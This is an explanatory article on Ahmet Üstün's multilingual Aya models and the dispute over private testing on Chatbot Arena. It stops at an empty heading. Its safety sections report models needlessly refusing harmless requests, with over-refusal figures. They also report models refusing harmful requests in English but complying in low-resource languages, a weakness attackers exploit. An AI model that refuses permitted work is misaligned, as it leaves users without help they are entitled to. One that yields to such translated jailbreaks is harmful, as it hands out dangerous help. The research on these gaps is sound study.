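# Ahmet Üstün's work on multilingual language models and the dispute over Chatbot Arena rankings

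## Who is Ahmet Üstün, and how did his team come to audit Chatbot Arena?

Ahmet Üstün is a research scientist at Cohere, a company that builds and sells large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. His best-known work is on Aya, a family of models that serve many more languages than the few most AI systems handle well. He also co-wrote, with twelve others, an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private testing and unequal access to data had distorted the rankings. LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this. The audit grew out of the way Chatbot Arena treated Aya Expanse, one of the Aya models.

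### From Turkish word forms to a hundred languages

Üstün studied electrical engineering and then cognitive science at Middle East Technical University in Turkey. His 2017 master's thesis was about how a program can learn the meanings of the parts of Turkish words. Turkish forms long words by stringing suffixes together, and most of these words appear too rarely for a program to learn each one as a separate item.

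In November 2018 he began a doctorate at the University of Groningen under Arianna Bisazza, Gosse Bouma and Gertjan van Noord. He studied transfer between languages, which means using what a model has learned from one language to improve it in another. On his personal page from those years, Üstün wrote that he aimed to adapt models efficiently to low-resource languages (those with little usable digital text) without "the curse of multilinguality". A model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as its makers add more, and the phrase refers to this problem. In 2020 he and his supervisors published UDapter, a grammar parser that addressed it with adapters, which are small language-specific modules inside a network that all the languages share. During an internship at NAVER LABS Europe in 2021, he applied adapters to machine translation that learns without paired sentences.

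He then joined Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm, now called Cohere Labs. NAVER LABS Europe introduced him in *Aya* (2024) as one of the Aya project's leading members, while BuzzRobot described him as leading the project in a talk notice, *Aya, a multilingual language model for 101 languages by Cohere*. The first description is safer, since some 3,000 researchers took part.

Üstün no longer works mainly on languages. He now leads Cohere's Code Agents team, which develops systems that write software with little supervision, according to his biography in Meetup's *How to make AI more accessible across the Globe?*, the announcement of a talk he gave in March 2026. The latest public record of his position, Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (June 2026), still lists him with the team. His March talk, however, was about Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. In the abstract, he describes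 the goal as powerful AI for people everywhere, "not just those with access to large-scale compute or dominant languages".

Üstün's role varies from paper to paper. He is first of seventeen authors on *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original 101-language model and won a best-paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) lists him as one of three principal senior advisors and gives his affiliation as Cohere rather than Cohere Labs. He is thirteenth of sixteen authors on *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a policy paper about the gap in AI capability and safety between languages. He is sixth of thirteen on the Arena audit, whose corresponding authors are Shivalika Singh, Marzieh Fadaee and Sara Hooker.

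In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually directed it, but a middle author's role is hard to infer from the order of names. By signing the audit, Üstün publicly endorsed its severe findings, including the charge that the conduct of some leading laboratories is "a new low for the AI research field". His signature doesn't show which analyses he carried out or whether he would have chosen those words himself. No statement of his own about the dispute has come to light, so the claims can only be attributed to the authors jointly.

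### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. It later became a separate project called LMArena, and its site is now arena.ai. A visitor types any request, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each comparison is called a battle. If an answer reveals a model's name, the site leaves that battle out of the scores. By the time of the audit in spring 2025, visitors had cast more than 3 million votes.

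Chatbot Arena filled a gap left by academic tests, which consisted largely of fixed multiple-choice questions. As Singh and colleagues point out, these no longer resembled the open-ended requests people were making. A fixed test can also leak into the data companies use to train their models. On Chatbot Arena the questions change every day and the judges are ordinary users, although Singh and colleagues note that these users lean towards software developers. Companies, journalists and academics came to treat the ranking as the standard one. The independent blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that billions of dollars of investment now depended on the scores. He gives no calculation for the figure, but his claim helps explain why a few places in the ranking matter to the companies.

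Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to draw strong opponents. The Arena therefore began with Elo, the running rating that chess players use, and in December 2023 it changed to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that estimates every competitor's strength from the whole record of paired contests. Each AI model i gets a positive number π_i for its strength, and the chance that it beats model j is

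P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model of strength 3 should thus beat a model of strength 1 in three battles out of four. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, since doubling both leaves the chance unchanged. The calculation is easier with the logarithm of the strength, β_i, which makes the formula P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). The Arena's software searches for the β values that make the recorded votes most probable.

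The published Arena score is this β, stretched by a constant and shifted by a starting value so that it looks like a chess rating. Singh and colleagues leave the constant unspecified. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so that for two scores R_i and R_j

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of battles, excluding ties, and a 50-point lead to about 57%. An 11-point lead corresponds to about 52%, or roughly one more win in every sixty battles than in an even match, a difference few users would notice.

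The ranking partly accounts for this. Each score has a confidence interval, a range within which the true value plausibly lies. When two models' intervals overlap, the votes aren't enough to tell which model is better. A model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly better than it, so several models can share a rank.

All of this depends on three assumptions, which the authors set out before they present any findings:

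- **Unbiased sampling.** The battles that enter the calculation must be representative of how each model performs. Nobody may choose which results count.
- **Transitivity.** If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, even if A and C have never met.
- **Connected comparisons.** A chain of battles must link every model to every other, directly or through common opponents.

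Transitivity is built into the formula, because giving each model a single number can only produce a single order. Real votes may not be transitive. Voters may prefer one model for programming and another for poetry, and the order will then depend on the mix of requests. A more basic requirement is that the comparisons be connected. If no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the votes contain no information about the distance between the groups.

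The Bradley–Terry calculation doesn't require every model to appear in the same number of battles. If the battles are representative, a model that appears rarely gets a less certain score, not a lower one. The calculation is designed to avoid the effect Willison suggests, in which a model that stays on the site longer has more chance to win battles and rise to the top. That would happen in a table of total wins. When a model appears rarely, its provider (the company or laboratory that submitted it) does lose users' requests and votes, which are valuable for improving later models.

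### A question about Aya Expanse

Cohere had entered two models, Command R and Command R+, in March 2024. In October it submitted Aya Expanse, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The team soon had the impression that Aya Expanse had a notably lower sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a model appears, than proprietary models, whose parameters are not public.

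In November 2024 the team asked the organisers about the difference. Singh and colleagues write that during those discussions they learned, without having asked, that some providers were testing several unreleased versions of a model on the site at once, under code names. By their account, only a few providers knew that this was possible. In December LMArena published a policy committing it to a consistent sampling rate across models. The authors believe their questions were part of the reason, which fits the dates but is their own inference.

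Üstün's team built Aya Expanse, the model at the centre of the dispute. He was due to speak about how they built it, alongside İrem Ergun and Beyza Ermis, at an online seminar on 12 November 2024, announced in Bilkent University's *Training Your Own State-of-the-Art Models & Building Aya Expanse* (2024). Üstün and Ermis are both among the audit's authors, but it is unclear whether either took part in the exchanges with LMArena, because the audit uses only "we".

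Even after the December policy, the team kept seeing what looked like unequal sampling, along with many models under code names. In January 2025 it began to collect battles systematically. The paper came out at the end of April.

### What the authors collected

The authors say their audit covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. These figures combine several datasets that cover different periods.

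| Collection | Size | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical battles | about 2 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | the two models, the winner, language and topic labels; mostly without the requests |
| Leaderboard records | 14,300 records on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | scores, ranks, numbers of battles, licences |
| Requests sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 one-turn conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | the text of users' requests |
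| Crawled battles | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | which models appeared, including unreleased ones |

The dates in the headline are those of the leaderboard records, which start in January 2024 because the Arena had changed its rating method the month before. The battle data covers a period that starts and ends earlier. The number of battles is approximate, since the authors write 1.8 million in one place and 2 million in others. LMArena had made most of them public. Cohere received another 43,729 privately, under a rule that lets a provider request 20% of the battles involving its own models.

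LMArena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the authors had to collect their own. They wrote a script that played about 150 battles a day on the site. It first asked both models who they were, which under the site's rules kept the battle out of the scores. Then it asked a question any model would get right, such as the capital of England, voted for a tie, and recorded the names the site revealed. When a model had a code name, the authors identified its owner from the model's answer about who made it, a method they admit is approximate.

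The evidence is therefore uneven. The findings on each provider's share of battles draw on more than a year of public records, but the count of unreleased models comes from the smallest of the four collections, which covers three months, including the run-up to a major release by Meta.

### Cohere's stake in the result

Cohere competes with the companies that the audit criticises. Eight of the thirteen authors, including all three corresponding authors, worked at Cohere or Cohere Labs. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The Allen Institute also had an interest in the outcome, because it has models on the Arena and the authors cite it as a provider whose models the site rarely showed. The authors' proposed reforms include fairer sampling and equal treatment of open-weight models when the site retires old ones, both of which would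 help Aya Expanse.

The authors disclose most of this. In the introduction, they list the models Cohere had submitted and say that this experience motivated the study. They also explain that Cohere appears in the paper's chart of companies that tested privately because they entered four unreleased versions in early 2025 to measure the benefit of such testing. They say Cohere had never tested privately before. Two of the entries were the same model, which they kept from LMArena at the time but report in the paper. They sent their recommendations to the organisers before publication. Willison shares many of their concerns but called the paper "quite a salty" one, and he quoted the passage about Aya Expanse to show why.

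Cohere's position also made parts of the audit possible, since only a provider receives the requests sent to its own models. Much of the argument does not depend on trusting the authors' motives. Anyone can recount the public battles, and publishing only the best of several results has the same statistical effect whoever does it. The authors have weaker evidence for their account of how LMArena treated "preferred" providers. They infer the preference partly from which companies turned up in three months of crawling and partly from conversations in November 2024, for which they give only their own side.

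## How did Aya extend AI to more languages, and did safety follow?

When Üstün and colleagues built the first Aya model, 73% of the popular datasets for instruction tuning were mainly in English. Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests and answers so that it does what a user asks. The team wanted a model that people could use in any of 101 languages, 51 of which they classed as lower-resourced.

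### Building a model for 101 languages

The team started from mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 101 languages. They knew mT5 was out of date, but no other open model covered as many languages. Adding a language during instruction tuning is hard if the base model wasn't trained on it, so the choice of mT5 determined which languages Aya could serve. The team had to leave out examples that volunteers had written in Wolof because mT5 didn't cover it.

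The training examples came from people, templates and machine translation. Volunteers from 110 countries wrote or corrected about 204,000 requests and answers in 65 languages. The Burmese group began with 35 volunteers and stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*.

Templates, which turn existing datasets into instructions, supplied far more material. For example, a template can turn a collection of news articles with summaries into many requests to summarise an article. At least two reviewers checked every template in the largest collection, and they rejected half of the English ones because the answers were too short, the wording repeated another template or the grammar was wrong. The team also used NLLB, a translation model, to translate English examples into up to 93 languages. Some of these examples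 paired real users' requests with answers generated by Command, Cohere's commercial model.

The sources differed enormously in size, so the team set how often training would draw on each.

| Source | Examples available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written requests and answers | 199,500 | 10% |
| Templated datasets | about 189 million | 20% |
| Translated English datasets | 7.5 million | 47.5% |
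| Translated answers from Command | 6.8 million | 22.5% |

Training used 25 million examples in all. At these weights, each human-written example appeared about twelve times on average, while fewer than 3% of the templated ones appeared at all.

The team tried three sets of weights for the training data. A version that drew 25% of its training from the human-written examples did worst on average, probably because training repeated each one more than 30 times and the model began to overfit. A version that favoured templates did best on multiple-choice tests. The team chose the third version, which favoured translated text, as the final Aya model. It was better at translation and open-ended requests, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its open-ended answers in 47% of cases and those of the template version in 31%.

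Machine translation produces stilted phrasing, which linguists call translationese, and errors, which the team suspected of causing many of Aya's own mistakes. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* defends using machine translation, arguing that for rare languages the added volume matters more than the loss of quality. The experiments partly support this. When the team added its sources one at a time, most of the improvement in translation came from adding the translated text. But GPT-4 compared the open-ended answers in only five languages, four of them well-resourced, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare languages.

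### Aya against mT0 and BLOOMZ

Two earlier open models, mT0 and BLOOMZ, followed instructions in 46 languages. Aya averaged 73.9% on four multiple-choice tests of kinds it had not trained on, compared with 72.9% for mT0 and 65.5% for BLOOMZ, which has 176 billion parameters. Aya's lead over mT0 is small, but it has the same base model and covers more than twice as many languages, so it would be expected to do worse because of the curse of multilinguality.

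To find out why Aya's average didn't fall, the team trained another model, mT0x, on the same base. They extended mT0's training data to 101 languages without rebalancing it, and the average fell to 65.8%. Aya and mT0x are the same size and cover the same number of languages, so Üstün and colleagues blame the data for most of that fall. More than half of mT0x's examples came from a handful of repetitive datasets. Size also matters. When the team trained smaller versions of Aya, the average dropped to 45.9% at 1.2 billion parameters, and they suspect that even 13 billion is too few for 101 languages.

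These four tests cover between 6 and 15 languages each, so they provide little evidence about most of Aya's 101 languages. A translation test covered 93 languages and measured overlap with reference translations. Aya scored 29.1 translating into English and 19.0 translating out of it, compared with 20.2 and 14.5 for mT0x. Aya's gains over mT0x were largest in lower-resourced languages.

Professional annotators also compared open-ended answers in seven languages. On average, they preferred Aya to the two mT0 models 75% to 80% of the time. mT0 was a weak baseline, since its answers averaged 49 characters and Aya's averaged 310. The annotators complained that Aya's answers were repetitive and contained factual errors and grammatical mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian.

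Progress across languages is hard to measure. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On a version that ChatGPT translated into 31 languages, Aya averaged 37.3% and mT0 31.5%. Even a perfect translation would have kept the exam's American focus. Shivalika Singh, the first author of the Arena audit, led a separate study in 2025, Global-MMLU, which found that 28% of MMLU questions require culture-specific knowledge. Of the questions that depend on geography, 84.9% concern only North America or Europe. A model can therefore lose marks in Yoruba for not knowing things that few Yoruba speakers would ask about. Singh's team released a version in 42 languages that labels the culturally sensitive questions so researchers can score them separately. Another test, INCLUDE, collects questions from local exams in 44 languages. It avoids the American focus, but because each language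 has different questions, its scores can't be compared directly between languages.

### Why the gap feeds itself

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, which Üstün co-signed, argues that the language gap will widen if nobody intervenes. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and this text is good only in languages that models already handle well. Developers also use models to grade answers, but these graders are least reliable in the languages with the least data, which makes it hard to tell whether a new model has improved there.

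Users of these languages also pay more, because companies charge for AI by the token and the software that splits text into tokens breaks many non-Latin scripts into more pieces. The extra tokens also take longer to process. The researchers with the most reason to work on the problem often lack computing power.

Aya also depends on machine translation. About 70% of its training used translated text, and the team called the quality of NLLB, the translation model, questionable for some languages.

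Safety has a similar imbalance. Most safety tests and most of the examples that teach models to refuse dangerous requests are in English, and they concentrate on harms familiar in Western countries. A model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in another language. Someone can exploit this deliberately, which puts everyone at risk, including English speakers. The weakness also gives ordinary users worse protection in their own language. The authors cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in lower-resource languages. They complain that international safety efforts, including the commitments 16 companies signed in Seoul in 2024, barely mention the subject.

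They ask governments to fund open test sets, some translated so that results are comparable and others written locally. They also want long-term funding for people who create data in endangered languages, and access to computing power for multilingual safety research in places where computing power is scarce. They say developers should state which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each, and they call for studies of which languages published safety work covers.

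These requests are for money and openness, and none would require a company to make its model equally safe in every language it offers. They would suit Cohere, which has invested heavily in multilingual models. The request for results by language is still useful, because an average can hide a language in which a model fails almost completely.

### Teaching Aya to refuse

The main Aya model had no safety training, so the team made a second version, Aya Safe. They used safety context distillation, which trains a model on a teacher model's safe answers to harmful requests.

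The method begins with a short instruction, placed before a user's request, that tells the model to check whether the request is harmful and, if so, to explain that it doesn't engage with such requests. The instruction, translated into each language, made Aya refuse 88% of harmful requests on average. The team didn't want to use it permanently, because such instructions also make models refuse harmless requests, and in early experiments this kind of wording sometimes made Aya's text more toxic.

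The team instead used the instruction to produce training examples. They gave it to an early version of Aya, the teacher, and had the model respond to 1,360 harmful requests per language. The requests came from two published collections, which the team had machine-translated where necessary. The team then paired each request, without the instruction, with the teacher's refusal. These pairs made up 3% of the training mix for Aya Safe, which learned to refuse without the instruction.

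The team held back 120 harmful requests per language for testing, and human raters judged the answers in Arabic, English and Hindi. They found 89–90% of Aya's answers harmful, compared with 4–11% of Aya Safe's. Aya Safe's rate was highest in Hindi. Üstün and colleagues report this as a reduction of 78–89%. The lower figure appears to be in percentage points, since a fall from 89% to 11% is 78 points but a proportional reduction of about 88%.

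GPT-4's ratings covered a wider set of 11 languages and showed a large improvement in all of them. Where human ratings also existed, the two agreed 93% of the time.

The safety training modestly reduced the model's general performance. Aya Safe lost between 0.2 and 3.2 points on the general benchmarks. On 200 ordinary requests, human raters preferred the original Aya's answers in 36% of cases and Aya Safe's in 28%, and called the rest a tie. The team checked the English and Turkish answers for needless refusals and found only one arguable case, in response to a harmless question about money.

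This is good evidence that the method works for familiar kinds of harmful request. It is weaker evidence about low-resource languages, because the team classes all three languages that people judged as higher-resourced. The test requests also came from one of the collections used in training, and the study excluded expert attempts to defeat the safeguards.

Before safety training, GPT-4 rated 65% of Aya's answers in Zulu and 71% in Scottish Gaelic as harmful. Both rates were lower than in better-resourced languages, contrary to the usual safety gap. The researchers attribute this to Aya writing Zulu and Scottish Gaelic too badly to give usable help. If they are right, making a model more fluent in a language can also make it more dangerous there, unless its safety training improves too.

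### From 101 languages to 23, then 70

Later in 2024 the project cut its coverage to 23 languages, first with Aya 23 and then with Aya Expanse, the model whose treatment on Chatbot Arena led to the audit. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), an outside study of Aya 23, the team chose depth over breadth after seeing that adding languages was hurting performance.

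Besides covering 78 fewer languages than the first Aya, Aya Expanse used a newer base model from Cohere. Its makers also trained it on judgements of which answers were better and merged several specialised models into one. Because these changes could also have improved its answers, we can't tell how much dropping languages helped.

In 2026, Tiny Aya returned to 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters, about a quarter of the first model's size. Cohere trained the base model itself on 6 trillion tokens and balanced the languages from the start. Salamanca and colleagues designed the software that splits text into tokens so that it would not break scripts such as Khmer and Telugu into many more pieces than English. They still relied on translation, but had other models rewrite some of the translated requests to sound natural and refer to local life. For part of the data, three larger models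 each wrote an answer in the target language, and one of them, Cohere's Command A, combined the best parts.

The resulting model, Tiny Aya, performed more evenly across languages than Google's Gemma3-4B, a model of similar size. On open-ended requests in 66 languages, an AI judge gave Tiny Aya an average score of 86.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6.2 between languages. Gemma averaged 77.6, with a standard deviation of 24.9. Tiny Aya also solved 39.2% of mathematical problems in African languages, compared with 17.6% for Gemma.

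Tiny Aya was weaker in mathematics and general knowledge, where its rivals were strongest. It solved 52.8% of problems across all 35 languages of the mathematics test, while Qwen3.5-4B, a Chinese model released a few weeks later, solved 62.5%. On Global-MMLU, Tiny Aya scored 44.9% and Qwen3.5-4B scored 54.8%. Better data had made 70 languages workable in a small model, but another model would have been a better choice for knowledge questions in a major language.

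An outside test in October 2026 was less favourable. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya strongly favours the best-resourced languages and underperforms on low- and mid-resource ones. The results may differ partly because this test includes languages, such as Abkhaz and Bororo, that are not among Tiny Aya's 70. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that the even performance Cohere measured extends to other tasks or to languages outside its list.

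### How large is the safety gap now?

Reviews of the research still describe a wide safety gap between languages. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, examined 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and found that models were typically safer in English than in other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that GPT-4's safeguards failed in 79% of attempts in low-resource languages and in fewer than 15% in high-resource ones. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures can't describe the models people use at the end of 2026.

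The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026). Lee, Maurya and colleagues reran MultiJail, an established set of harmful requests, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. They found that the gap had largely closed for the leading models, a substantial change from the GPT-4 results. But this is only one public test, which developers may have used to improve their models, and it covers only ten languages.

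Small models, which people can run on their own devices, vary much more. Salamanca and colleagues evaluated several of them on MultiJail and on an English test that measures both needless refusals and failures to refuse.

| Model | Safe answers, average of 10 languages | Safe answers, worst language | Harmless English requests refused | Unsafe English requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 91.1% | 87.0% | 10.4% | 15.5% |
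| Gemma3-4B | 88.7% | 79.9% | 3.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 53.7% | 2.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 32.5% |

The average scores differ by about five points, but the scores in the worst language differ by 85 points. Tiny Aya's scores are the most consistent across languages, though it also refuses more harmless requests. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Command A judged whether the MultiJail answers were safe and had also helped write the safe answers in Tiny Aya's training data.

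A model can score low on safety because its answers are invalid rather than dangerous. In Swahili, 91% of Qwen3-4B's answers were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises the general problem that a safety test of free-form answers may confuse poor grammar with poor safety when the model can barely write the language. Both failures serve Swahili speakers badly, but they need different remedies.

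Researchers disagree about why safety training carries over badly between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity already separates harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages, but the models often fail to turn that distinction into a refusal. A light adjustment to this step improved safety without retraining the model.

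*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that requests in the languages it studied connect only weakly to the internal patterns that mark harmful requests in English, although this evidence is correlational. If the connection is that weak, developers will need safety examples in each language. Tiny Aya's versions were safest in the languages for which their training included such examples, which is consistent with this.

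For many languages, nobody has the data to train or test on. Of the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues classified, 89.7% include at least one language from the best-resourced group and only 7.7% include any from the least-resourced. Even these figures may overstate coverage. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French content of about twenty resources and found that claims of broad coverage often did not hold when its authors inspected a single language.

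## Does private testing inflate Arena scores?

From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script on Chatbot Arena and repeatedly found models with names such as "kronus", "gaia" and "unicorn-engine-3". These were private variants, which are unreleased versions that providers were testing. The researchers attributed 27 of them to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They argue that a provider who tests many variants and publishes only the best result gets too high a score. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers accept that the effect exists but call it minimal.

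### Counting the private variants

These counts rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental models gave answers naming ChatGPT or a Google model, and the researchers could reassign them to LMArena because they recognised the project.

Another weakness of the Meta count is that it may include models Meta didn't train. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so other people can build on them, and the resulting models may still give their name as Llama. For nine of the 27, including all seven "unicorn-engine" models, the answer printed in the paper gives the name Llama and what it stands for, but not who trained the model. If none of those nine were Meta's, the count would fall to 18, still well above Google's.

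Other gaps in the data make the count too low. It leaves out 14 variants whose owners are unknown and 16 more Meta variants that the authors found on the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. The count also covers only the three months before Meta released Llama 4, which may not be typical of Meta or allow a fair comparison with its rivals. LMArena didn't contest the figure of 27 in its reply. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

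"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that private testing began before the period its data covers. Google took first place in the Arena on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st with another model. The paper describes this sequence as unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but the dates don't show how many versions Google tested.

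### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", reached second place on Chatbot Arena. It was different from the version people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder reported that the downloadable version did significantly worse.

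This is a different problem from picking the luckiest of several scores. Meta released a different model from the one voters judged, so even a perfectly accurate score would have been a poor guide to the released model. When the audit came out, LMArena's main defence was that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison objected that a provider can still choose which variant to release after seeing all the scores. The defence was also untrue for Llama 4, because LMArena published a score for a model that Meta didn't release.

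### Was private testing a secret?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many variants as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answers that its policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024.

The policy that LMSYS (2024) published covers most of the practice. A provider could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The organisers would collect votes until the rating settled or the provider withdrew the model, share the result privately, and then remove the model from the site. But the policy describes testing "an unreleased model" and does not mention entering ten or twenty at once and keeping the best. In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which amounts to conceding that the existing one did not.

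LMArena says that any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. Its best example is Cohere, which it had helped to test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models. That was two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. (The paper's tables show six for Cohere by the end of March.) The comparison is awkward for the paper, which Cohere staff led. But Cohere started testing privately only after its conversations with the organisers in November 2024, so its example shows only what a company could do once it knew about private testing.

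*The Leaderboard Illusion* also offers thin evidence that other providers did not know about private testing. The paper concludes that only some providers had been told because it found no private variants from academic laboratories, but those laboratories may have had nothing to test. It cites no case in which LMArena refused a request for private testing.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

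Suppose a provider enters the same model twice under two names. Each copy meets different opponents, requests and voters, so one will score a little higher by luck. Publishing only the higher score inflates the model's result, and the inflation tends to grow with the number of copies. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants.

The paper's appendix proves that the highest of N scores is higher on average than a single score, provided the scores vary. Let F(x) be the chance that one score falls below x. The chance that all N scores fall below x is F(x) to the power N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. For those values of x, the highest score is more likely than a single score to exceed x, so its average is higher.

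The size of the effect depends on how noisy each score is. For a model in evenly matched battles, the authors put the standard deviation of the score, its typical distance from the true value, at about

347 / √n points,

where n is the number of votes. At 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points. They then estimate the expected excess of the best of N identical variants as the standard deviation times √(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 variants. That formula is an approximation that runs high for numbers this small. The table uses the exact average of the highest of N normally distributed scores instead. These are fresh calculations from the authors' noise formula, and neither side published them.

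| Identical variants tested | Expected excess at 1,000 votes each | Expected excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants. Ten already produce about two-thirds of the excess that fifty do.

Chance may also push the scores of similar variants in the same direction. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used Meta's 27 variants as their reference case. In their scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. However, they studied fixed tests, where every variant answers the same questions. On Chatbot Arena, each variant gets different requests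 and voters, so chance should affect their scores more independently, and the equivalent number of independent variants should be closer to 27.

A winner's score can be overstated even without private testing. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 14 ordinary benchmarks and estimated that the top score on each was too high, by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, they estimated the excess at 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that test's record score in 2025 were smaller than this. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky results, and private testing adds another round of selection before the public one.

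### From 100 points to 11

The two sides have published very different estimates of what private testing is worth.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain | Do the variants truly differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, first version | 10 | about 100 points | yes, by an assumed amount |
| Singh and colleagues, revised version | 20 | about 50 points | yes, by an assumed amount |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 | 17.7 points | no |
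| LMArena | 50 | about 11 points | no |

In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena criticised the first figure. The authors had drawn scores at random from a bell curve centred on 1200 and plotted the highest. LMArena pointed out that the gain depended entirely on the width of the curve, which the authors had chosen arbitrarily, and that the simulation contained no battles. This criticism is right. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the noise at 3,000 votes.

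In the revised version, the authors simulated battles, estimated the scores with the Bradley–Terry model and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. They left the earlier claim of 100 points from ten variants in the summary that opens the same chapter, so the paper now contradicts itself. The revised figure still depends on an assumption about how much the variants differ. For 20 variants to produce a gain of 50 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, nearly all of it from real differences in how much voters like each variant.

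LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data and entered the same model up to 50 times, found a gain of 11 points. That is close to the 14 in the table above and not far from the 17.7 in "The Leaderboard Illusion", so the two sides nearly agree when both assume identical variants and 3,000 votes.

Most of the remaining dispute is about what to call a real difference. In the appendix, the authors give each variant its own true score. The formula for the gain becomes

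√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N),

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ_noise that of the luck. More votes shrink σ_noise towards zero but leave σ_true alone, and the authors conclude that the "selection bias does not vanish". LMArena replies in the note that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job. If voters truly prefer one of twenty versions and the provider releases it, users get a better model and the score describes it correctly.

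LMArena has the stronger statistical argument. Xu and colleagues define the bias as the expected gap between the winning variant's measured score and its true score. Real differences between variants reduce that gap, because the top scorer is then more likely to be the best variant than the luckiest. If each variant received 3,000 votes, about 47 of the revised simulation's 50 points would reflect voters' real preference for the winning variant, and about 3 would reflect luck. This calculation appears in neither side's work.

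Singh and colleagues still have a point about fairness. In another simulation, family A's models are weaker on average than family B's. A's maker tests several models and publishes the best, while B's maker enters only one, and A ends up ranked higher. The score is accurate for the model A's maker released, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that A's maker builds better models. The advantage disappears if both makers can test equally, so the argument about access matters more than the one about points. Singh and colleagues included this simulation in their NeurIPS 2025 slides, along with the live experiments described below.

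Voters' preferences may also matter. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well on the site. A provider choosing among 27 variants by Arena score will tend to pick one whose style suits Arena visitors, which may not be the most useful variant elsewhere. More votes would not correct this, because the votes accurately reflect the visitors' taste. Neither side's simulation measures this effect. The customised Llama 4 suggests that it can be large, although Meta had tuned that model for the purpose rather than only selecting it from several variants.

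### Two experiments on the live site

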